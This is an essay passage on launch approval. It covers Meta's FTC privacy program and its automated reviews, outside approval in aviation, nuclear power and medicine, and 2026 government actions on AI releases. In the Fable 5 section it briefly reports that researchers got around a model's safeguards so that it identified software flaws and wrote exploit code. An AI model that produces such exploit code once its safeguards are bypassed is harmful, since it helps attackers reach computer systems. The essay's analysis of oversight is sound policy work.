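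Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must also certify to the FTC, every quarter and every year, that the program complies in all material respects. The FTC (2019) warned that a false certification would expose them personally to civil and criminal penalties. But the order lets Zuckerberg rely on his own knowledge, statements from staff and summaries of the reviews, so he can honestly certify a program with serious faults if nobody has told him about them.

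### No stated power to refuse

When the FTC announced the settlement, it said the privacy committee would remove Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions. The order's text restricts control over launches less than that suggests. Reviewers can reject a product, but no clause expressly forbids the company to launch it anyway, and the order allows a review to end in only a "recommendation". The committee has no stated power over a particular product, and the assessor judges the program, mostly after products have launched.

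On the scale of powers, this is a mandatory review with unusually good job protection for the people who run it. Launching without a review breaches the order, so a missing review stops a launch. Reviewers may have gained more power from this than the order's text suggests. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for NPR, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, that before the 2025 change, Meta's product teams could not send updates to billions of users until risk assessors had approved them. Meta does not appear to have published how often the assessors refused or an executive overrode them.

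The FTC tried to go much further in 2023. It wrote that it had reason to believe Facebook had failed to run an effective privacy program, and it proposed barring every new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the program fully complied and had no material gaps. This would have given an outside firm a veto over everything Meta released, which is the top of the scale. The veto would have been clumsy, since a gap in employee training could have delayed an unrelated camera feature.

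At a hearing, Meta's lawyer told the commissioners that the company "vigorously" disputed the allegations, and argued that they could not reopen the order in any case (FTC transcript, 2024). The commissioners decided in January 2025 that they could (FTC, *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, 2025). An appeals court later revived Meta's challenge (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). Meta has also told a federal judge in Washington that his court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). The proposed pause on launches does not appear to have taken effect.

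### The 2025 questionnaire

In March 2025 Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the company was "empowering product teams". Over the next two months Meta expanded a new review process, which internal documents seen by Allyn and Bond described. For most changes it works like this:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. An AI system returns an "instant decision" that identifies the areas of risk and the requirements the project has to meet.
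3. The team makes the changes and verifies that it has met the requirements.
4. The team launches.

Staff still review some projects by hand, such as those with new risks or where the product team wants more feedback. But manual review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of risk assessments, including most of those for critical algorithm updates and new safety features.

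The software sets the conditions for a launch, but the team that wants to launch describes the product at the start and confirms at the end that it has met the conditions. Because the team supplies most of the evidence, it holds much of the real authority. It also has an incentive to describe its project in the way that brings the fewest requirements.

A review based on written answers can also miss errors when the answers are honest. Facebook told parents that children on Messenger Kids, its app for under-13s, could talk only to contacts their parents had approved. According to the FTC's 2023 document, a coding error let some children into group chats with unapproved people for about a year, until July 2019. An engineer filling in a questionnaire would presumably have written that the app checked every contact. A human reviewer, like an automated one, would have missed the error when reading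 that answer, and only someone who tested the app could have caught it.

Zvika Krieger, former head of Meta's responsible innovation team, told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He accepted that automation could streamline reviews but thought pushing it too far would make them worse. A former executive said that launching more products faster, with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition", created higher risks. Another former employee called the change almost self-defeating, because outsiders who scrutinize Meta's launches regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously.

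Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audits the automated decisions. But the documents showed that the company was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people and integrity. This does not quite contradict Meta's reply, because even sensitive areas include trivial changes, such as new wording in a parental-control menu. Under the new process, the product team often decides which changes are trivial and which are dangerous.

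Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, made a better case for the change. She told Allyn and Bond that automated systems could cut duplicated work, and that a company wanting both speed and quality would have to rely more on AI because people can review only so much in the time they have. She added that people would still have to check those systems.

Automation does less to address the complaint that separate reviewers let product teams disown risk. Under the new process, teams must verify their own work, which should make them feel more responsible. But a team that has met every listed requirement can blame the software for omitting one as easily as it could once blame a reviewer. Meta also judges product teams partly on how fast they launch, and the questionnaire doesn't change that.

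### Whether fewer reviews can catch more harm

Meta's 90% target and its promise to automate only low-risk decisions could both be sound, because most product changes at a large company are probably minor. A lot depends on how reviewers use the time they save.

Suppose that a company makes 10,000 changes a year and that 100 of them are dangerous. Its reviewers look at everything in a hurry and catch 70 of the 100. The company then lets software handle 9,000 changes and sends the other 1,000 to the same reviewers, who now have ten times as long for each. Three invented cases show how the result can vary:

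| Dangerous changes that reach a reviewer | Reviewers kept | Share they catch | Dangerous changes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | All | 95% | 76 |
| 60 | All | 95% | 57 |
| 80 | One in ten | 70% | 56 |

In the first case, automation makes users safer. In the second, the sorting is worse, and careful reviewers cannot make up for dangerous changes they never see. In the third, the sorting is good, but the company takes all the savings by dismissing reviewers, so those who remain are as rushed as before and the benefit of closer attention is lost. The table somewhat understates the benefit of automation because it assumes that the software's requirements never make a dangerous change safe.

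Meta took at least part of its savings as job cuts. In October 2025 it cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organization, and insiders said that most of those affected had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes Protti's memo telling staff that "we don't need as many roles". Briefly's *Meta told some employees their jobs are being replaced by tech* reports that Protti also wrote that automation was freeing teams for "the most complex and high-impact challenges". Both statements could be true if Meta cut a smaller share of its reviewers than of its reviews. The reports do not say how many reviewers remained, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have more time for difficult cases.

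Officers with job security can disagree with the chief executive, but they may not want to restrain the company. Protti, the chief privacy officer for product, can be removed from the compliance role only with the privacy committee's agreement, yet he defended the automation and announced the cuts. He may believe that the new process works better. He told staff that it had brought "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes", and he has a personal reason to care whether that is true because he has to certify the program to the FTC.

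Meta's record only slightly weakens the case for embedding safety specialists in product teams, because Meta gave those teams more responsibility for risk without giving them more specialists. It disbanded its responsible innovation team, which had given early advice on design, and then reduced the number of people reviewing products before launch.

### What the assessor, the courts and the states have found

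Protiviti's first report, in July 2021, covered the new privacy program's first six months. It found the main foundations in place but enough gaps that "substantial additional work" was necessary. The public version of the FTC's 2023 document blacks out the details about privacy review. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* described sections of the assessment that suggested adequate compliance in some areas, such as facial recognition, but so much was missing that nobody outside could judge compliance as a whole. The assessor was also looking at human review when it was new, so the findings are poor evidence for going back to it.

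The order does not require a person to conduct a privacy review, so automation probably does not breach it. But the assessor must judge whether the process is effective. Assessments cover two-year periods, counted from the end of the first assessment in April 2021. The period that covers most of the time the automated system has operated ends in April 2027, and the report is due within 60 days of that date. The assessor can raise problems with the privacy committee sooner, at the quarterly meetings.

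The lawsuits of 2026 dealt largely with events before the change, but they gave Meta a chance to argue against outside supervision. In May, a compliance executive testified in New Mexico that a court-ordered monitor would only slow the development of new child safety features, according to *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told* (Salvatore, 2026). The objection is fair for any reviewer who delays every change, because that would delay safeguards too. A court could exempt safeguards from the delay, but someone would then have to decide which features qualify.

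Meta's August settlement with the states covers some of the harms to teenagers that the FTC order leaves out. An auditor gets access to raw data, internal documents and staff. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise "non-binding", according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, welcomed the independent check but told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The public will get summaries, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). These may show whether the protections work, but probably not whether an automated review approved a feature that a person would have stopped.

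### The independent function in European law

Article 41 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the largest platforms to have a compliance function that is independent of the people who build and run the product and has "sufficient authority, stature and resources". Its head must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the company's highest management body.

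This function has a broader scope than the FTC's privacy program. Compliance officers must ensure that the platform identifies and reduces the systemic risks listed in Article 34 of the Act, which include harm to minors and to elections. A European compliance officer could therefore have cited a legal duty in the kind of dispute where Facebook's integrity staff mostly had to rely on persuasion.

Article 41, like the FTC order, gives no right to refuse a launch. The head of compliance "may raise concerns", but the management body remains responsible for decisions. The management body must also approve any removal of the head. If executives sit on that body, this is weaker protection than the FTC order gives.

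Article 41 allows a product team to review its own work, or to use software to do it, as long as someone outside the team monitors the result. Meta's audits of its automated decisions could serve that purpose if the auditors are independent enough. The 2025 change may also affect European users less than others. According to an internal announcement described by Allyn and Bond, Meta's headquarters in Ireland was to keep control of decisions and oversight for products and user data in the EU. If Irish staff still review by hand what software approves elsewhere, Meta has the data to compare the two methods directly.

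## The view that approval must come from outside: aviation, nuclear power and medicine

Meta's privacy reviewers and the compliance officers that European law requires can object to a launch, but no rule explicitly gives them the right to stop one. The company whose plans they judge also pays their salaries. People who want outside approval think no internal reorganization can fix this, because whoever appoints the reviewers, sets their pay and writes their rules can also overturn a refusal. At most companies, those are the people who want the launch.

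Two further arguments support this view. A company's reviewers, however honest, work for an organization that bears only part of the harm, while an agency acting for the public should count all of it. A company that delays a launch alone can also lose customers to rivals, but a legal requirement delays the rivals too, or at least those in the same country.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, wanted AI labs to run like nuclear plants, and others have proposed approval modeled on aviation's. Airliners, reactors and medicines are the usual examples because selling or running them without permission is illegal.

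### Three arrangements

| Arrangement | Who employs the reviewer | Where the power comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a regulator | The government | A law that bans the product until the regulator agrees | Certificates for aircraft designs, licenses for reactors, approval of new drugs |
| Delegated sign-off | Usually the manufacturer | A regulator or the law gives it to particular employees | Boeing employees who act for the aviation regulator; the Qualified Person at a European drug maker |
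| A protected internal unit | The manufacturer | The company, which the law obliges to have such a unit and keep it independent | Quality staff at nuclear plants and American drug factories |

Approval by a regulator and delegated sign-off are both at the top of the scale of powers, because the company's leaders have no right to overrule either. A protected internal unit can be anywhere on the scale, depending on whether the law lets it refuse approval or only guarantees it a hearing.

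### How the FAA shares its work with manufacturers

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before anyone can sell the aircraft. Each aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, and Congress first allowed delegation in the 1920s, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. Other countries' regulators delegate too, partly because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best.

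For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it expanded delegation to whole companies and let experienced ones choose and manage the employees who would act for it. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, then known as authorized representatives. They had to act independently of Boeing while doing delegated work, though Boeing still paid them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes a newspaper interview with an engineer who had worked under both systems. He said that under the old one, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to decide as the FAA would.

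The FAA meant to delegate routine, well-understood designs and keep new or critical ones for itself. For a long time the results looked excellent. American airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights between 2010 and 2018. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve some of the credit, but that record would have been very unlikely if the certification system had regularly let dangerous designs through.

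### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus. Program managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. The aircraft was an update of a design the FAA first certified in 1967, and its larger engines changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. The software relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two.

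In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the crash killed 189 people. In March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

In 2013, the FAA initially planned to delegate 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The work it first kept and later delegated included safety documents about MCAS. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, and there were about 60 Boeing representatives for each FAA engineer.

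Several of those representatives knew about the weaknesses in MCAS:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee's investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
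- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed to the plan.
- In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. In 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activation. Colleagues did not deal with the problem properly, and the FAA did not hear of it from the representative.

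These people held the kind of power that supporters of outside approval want, and some of them had the relevant knowledge, but they seem to have had no duty to pass it on. The committee conceded that their silence did not always break an FAA rule. A representative could check that a design complied with the regulations, keep a wider worry inside Boeing and still have met the written requirements of the job.

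Pressure probably contributed. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former leaders of the MAX program told investigators that they knew of the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant problem. The survey does not establish that pressure changed any decision about MCAS. But delegated sign-off depends on representatives being willing to refuse, and the results give reason to doubt that many of those who answered would have been.

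Democratic staff wrote the House report and had an interest in blaming an agency under a Republican administration, but other investigators broadly agreed with them. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation structure did not make the representatives independent enough. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which is more worrying than if they had violated it.

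It is harder to know whether the FAA would have caught the problem if it had kept the work. A panel of international regulators thought fully informed FAA specialists would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower other controls. But some of the FAA's engineers were new and had little experience certifying aircraft. In March 2016, FAA officials let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual without knowing that Boeing had just made the system more powerful.

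### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It gave the FAA a say over which employees a manufacturer picks for delegated work and made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with those employees. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The act also ordered a review by a panel of outside experts. The panel spent a year on more than 250 interviews and 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and reported in February 2024.

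By then Boeing had separated the management of its delegated employees from its design engineers and appointed an ombudsperson for them. The panel thought these changes had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that Boeing could still punish a refusal through an employee's salary or furlough ranking. Supervisors who influenced an engineer's pay and career also helped assess the engineer's delegated work. Some engineers had officially been given a new supervisor but still reported to the old one. Product safety accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022.

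A law against interference therefore left employers many of their ordinary ways to reward and punish employees. Prosecutors can prove that an employer made a threat more easily than they can prove that a disappointing raise was a punishment.

In January 2024, as the expert panel was finishing its work, a plug covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. Boeing had assembled the aircraft incorrectly, so approval of the design could not have prevented the accident. Flying's *DOT Audit* reported that the inspector general later judged the FAA's oversight of the 737 and 787 production lines "not effective". In September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

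The FAA can also take back the power it delegates, a sanction that no committee inside a company can match. After the crashes it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that Boeing had regained this final check before delivery. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reported that the July 2026 decision followed an eight-month safety review.

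### Nuclear power and independence from the schedule

Operating a nuclear power plant in the United States requires a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The license's detailed conditions include one on the plant's own quality staff, set out in Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Appendix B applies to any work that affects safety-related equipment. The NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance* explains that licensees must describe their quality program to the NRC and control changes to it. A plant's managers therefore can't quietly rewrite the program.

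Appendix B requires quality staff to report to a level of management that gives them enough authority and freedom, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". NRC (2009) highlighted the passage in a presentation, and CustomsMobile, a site that reposts federal regulations, still had the same wording in August 2026. The conflict between safety and cost or schedule is the central problem of a launch review, and nothing in the published rules of OpenAI or Anthropic addresses it as directly.

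That passage gives quality staff the authority to identify problems, recommend or provide solutions, and verify that the solutions were carried out, but it does not say they can shut down the reactor.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio showed how both this protection and the regulator above it can fail. In 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks around the metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel, and it asked the plants most at risk to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown planned for the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then accepted a compromise date in February 2002.

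In March 2002 workers found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor lid. Only a stainless-steel liner less than half an inch thick still held back the pressurized water. Nobody was hurt, but the plant stayed closed for two years.

Deposits of the acid had been building up on the lid for years, and staff had seen some of them. In its own investigation, FirstEnergy blamed managers' focus on production and a habit of doing only the minimum that regulations required. Appendix B was in force throughout this period. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the agency's decision to wait. A regulator loses no revenue when a plant closes, but the owner's loss would have been immediate and certain, while the cracks were only suspected. FirstEnergy later paid $28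 million and admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the earlier inspections.

### Medicines: approving the product and every batch

The United States has required a safety application for new drugs since 1938. Under the original law, an application took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Despite pressure from the company, Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer handling the case, repeatedly judged the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Late in 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application.

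Kelsey had to work around a rule that treated the FDA's silence as consent, and an understaffed safety team would face the same problem if launches went ahead unless it objected. Congress reversed that rule in 1962. Since then, a company has had to show that its drug is effective as well as safe, and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. The FDA uses a similar process, called premarket approval, for the riskiest medical devices, such as replacement heart valves. For most other devices that need review, the maker only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

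The easier route avoids a lot of repeated testing, but a series of small changes can add up to a product very different from the one that was thoroughly tested. The same problem affected the MAX, which Boeing certified as an amendment to the 1967 design. The Transportation Department's inspector general recommended that the FAA update its rule on changed products to account for new technology, and the recommendation is still listed as open.

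After the FDA approves a drug, somebody must still check what the factory makes. *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, a US federal regulation in the eCFR, requires every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging and finished products. This goes further than Appendix B because it gives an internal unit the power to refuse, and a factory manager who ships a rejected batch breaks the law.

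Companies sometimes get around the quality unit. FDAnews reported a finding about a manufacturer whose written procedures left out the unit's authority to approve and reject batches. Someone outside the unit had approved the manufacturing and quality records for a batch of lidocaine cream and then released it. An inspector could spot this easily by checking the name on the batch record against the rule on who must decide. There would be much less evidence if an AI lab's chief executive talked a safety officer out of an objection.

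In the European Union, an individual decides whether each batch of a drug can go on sale. A manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, who needs a relevant degree and practical experience. This person must first certify in a register that the factory made and tested the batch according to the law and the drug's authorization. The manufacturer hires and pays the Qualified Person, but national authorities can suspend one who neglects the job. A company that dismissed its Qualified Person for refusing a batch would have to find another willing to certify it.

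Rejecting a batch of a drug is a much smaller decision than rejecting the drug. The company loses some stock but keeps selling the drug, so the signer does not have to block the whole business. Copies of an AI model are identical, so inspecting them in batches would be pointless. The closest equivalent would be a signature for each update, which might be more practical than a single large decision about the model. Someone who refuses updates fairly often would also find it less extraordinary to refuse a whole model.

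### Conditions for an effective refusal, and whether AI meets them

In these industries, refusal seems to have worked best when the company could not sell without a signature, both sides had agreed on the tests beforehand, signing improperly had legal consequences, and signers could refuse for good reason without losing their jobs. Some of these conditions would be far easier to meet for AI models than others.

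A legislature could pass a law requiring a regulator's approval for AI models, but it would be difficult to decide what needs approval. An aircraft design stays mostly fixed for years, while a lab may change a model's training, filters, tools or instructions every few weeks. A lab can also use a new model internally long before selling it. If a lab finished a new model every four months and a regulator took ten months to review each one, the lab would have built two successors by the time customers could use the first model. Ten months is about what the FDA aims for with an ordinary new drug.

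Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a medical device, including one that uses AI, together with a plan for changing it later. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and does not need to apply again for changes that follow the plan. This works well for software that looks for tumors on a scan, because it is clear what would count as an improvement. A general-purpose AI model has no such single purpose, but a lab could still agree in advance that certain changes, such as weaker safeguards or access to new tools, always need new approval.

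Agreed tests are the condition that AI is furthest from meeting. An airliner's structure must survive one and a half times the greatest load its designers expect in service, and anyone can see whether the wing breaks. A laboratory can measure whether a batch of tablets contains the permitted amount of the drug. By contrast, Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether the company's models might already have crossed its threshold for automated research. Without a standard, a refusal rests on expert opinion that other experts can dispute, and the company employs most of the experts.

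The 737 MAX shows that even mature tests can be unreliable when a design is new. Regulators assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, but Boeing's own pilot had needed more than ten. Many aviation standards came from crash investigations, and nobody wants to develop standards for catastrophic AI risk that way. Regulators can still refuse approval when tests are immature. Kelsey held back thalidomide without proof that it was dangerous, because she could insist that the company's evidence was inadequate. A regulator with that right could hold back an AI model whose tests were uninformative, but might then never approve anything.

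Legal liability depends on the tests as well. Leaving conscience aside, a signer has a personal reason to refuse only when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *R*

Here *p* is the chance that the product does serious harm, *d* is the chance that investigators can then show the signer should have refused, *L* is the signer's penalty and *R* is what the signer loses in pay or promotion by refusing. With the 5% chance of harm from the stranger-matching example, a 50% chance of proof and a penalty worth ten years' pay, the left side is three months' pay, so the signer would refuse unless doing so meant losing more than that. If the tests are so vague that the chance of proof is 5%, the left side falls to about nine days' pay, and the loss of a bonus would be enough to make the signer approve the launch.

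Liability is a still weaker deterrent for rare disasters. If the chance of harm is one in ten thousand, the expected penalty is a few hours' pay even with a 50% chance of proof, although the disaster might kill thousands of people. Raising the penalty does not help much, since one person can lose only so much. Penalties for the company can be far larger, but its leaders may expect that no court will hold them fully responsible for a catastrophe, or that the company would not survive to pay.

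Reducing *R* is more promising, and protection from dismissal would partly achieve this. Lawmakers could extend the nuclear or aviation rules to AI safety staff without waiting for better tests. Boeing's experience suggests that the rules should also cover pay, assignments and appraisals, and that nobody responsible for the launch should make those decisions. AI labs would need one more rule, because many employees own shares whose value may rise with a successful release, and a signer who stands to gain a lot of money from the launch is not very independent, even if protected from dismissal.

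### The cost of waiting

The FAA certified the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft, in October 2026 after years of delays (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Boeing had announced the model in 2017. In the meantime, airlines that had ordered it flew older aircraft that burned more fuel. The FAA was not responsible for the whole delay, because Boeing also had to redesign an engine de-icing system that could overheat.

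In medicine, delaying approval can cause deaths that are harder to see than deaths from a bad drug. Patients whom an unapproved drug would have saved rarely appear in any statistics about the regulator. Officials may face a congressional hearing for approving a harmful drug, but they usually face no complaint for delaying a useful one. AIDS patients drew attention to the harm from delay in 1988, when they surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The FDA then sped up reviews for serious diseases, which shows that a regulator can respond to this harm, though it took pressure from a large and desperate group of patients.

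AI models have so many uses that delaying one for outside approval might slightly harm almost anyone, and few would know it. The delay could also give an advantage to developers in countries that do not require approval. Approval is expensive, so large labs might cope with the requirement more easily than small ones and might even welcome it for that reason.

These drawbacks matter more for some risks than for others. If a company can switch off a chatbot feature in an afternoon, a long review would often do more harm than it prevented. Publishing a model's weights is much more like selling an aircraft that nobody can ground, because the copies can't be recalled.

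### Capture by the industry

A regulator can also come to favor the interests of the companies it supervises, which is known as regulatory capture. The House committee used the term for the FAA, describing managers who had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists over rudder cable protection on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In 2023, the expert panel heard that FAA managers were still making agreements with Boeing that overruled the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's delegated employees, without consulting them.

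During the investigation into the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican.

Companies can gain influence over their regulators without bribery. In an FAA staff survey from 2019 and 2020, an employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so, but the complaint fits Aghion and Tirole's model very well. The FAA had the formal right to decide, but Boeing had the knowledge and therefore much of the real authority. Funding can also give companies influence. Drug companies have paid fees toward the FDA's reviews since 1992, which has sped up approvals but also made the agency partly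 dependent on the companies it judges.

An AI regulator would be especially vulnerable to this. The people best able to judge a frontier model mostly work for the labs or could earn far more there, and the labs control the computers needed for the most thorough tests. A short-staffed agency would probably delegate much of the work to the labs' employees, as the FAA did. It could still have its own specialists assess the newest and most dangerous capabilities, require the employees who sign off to report doubts that fall outside the formal tests, and let them report directly to the agency. Boeing's representatives had no duty to report such doubts, and Boeing's procedures made it difficult for them to contact the FAA directly.

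## What outside powers over AI launches exist

American law does not require the government's permission to release an AI model, as it does to sell an airliner or a new drug. In June 2026 the Trump administration nevertheless used a legal order to make Anthropic withdraw two models that customers were already using, and OpenAI held back a third at the administration's request. State and European laws apply more widely, but they mostly require a lab to follow safety rules it wrote itself.

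### The executive order of June 2026

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. A lab can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, based on classified tests of the model's cybersecurity abilities. The lab can then give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners with the government.

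The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials can ask to see a model but cannot delay or forbid its release, which puts them near the bottom of the scale of powers. The tests cover only cybersecurity, so the framework would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

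The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) found that it was still unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for cyber defense. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

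On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the flaw as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so other researchers with the Amazon report could repeat the test. The government's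 letter gave no details of its concern.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The Commerce Department let some American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable came back on July 1, after 19 days.

This was a veto from outside the company, the strongest power on the scale, although the government used it after the launch. Its legal basis is doubtful. The Commerce Department sent a letter telling a single company that it needed an export license. The requirement took effect immediately, without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by customers from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but covered all foreign nationals and did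 not explain what those uses were.

The essay also questions whether using a model over the internet is an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer without receiving the model's weights, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a foreign lab can copy many of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. A legal technology company sued on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may not decide the question.

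### The staged release of GPT-5.6

In the same month, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026).

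OpenAI began the limited preview on June 26. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

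Axios's *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official was probably right that the law required no permission. But two weeks before the preview, OpenAI had seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market. The government had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over this launch, without formal authority.

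Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with U.S. officials, including the commerce and treasury secretaries, but did not say what the changes were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the delay made the model safer.

### State and European rules on internal responsibility

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must write, publish and comply with a framework for preventing catastrophes, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. A lab must describe its internal governance, but it can choose who approves a launch and what evidence they need. The attorney general can seek penalties for a breach but cannot delay a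 release.

Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. In response to opponents, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) called the final act "foundational but limited".

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). An earlier version required each developer to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but in 2026 lawmakers replaced that article with one closer to California's law. New York's law could still become stricter, because a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make further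 rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

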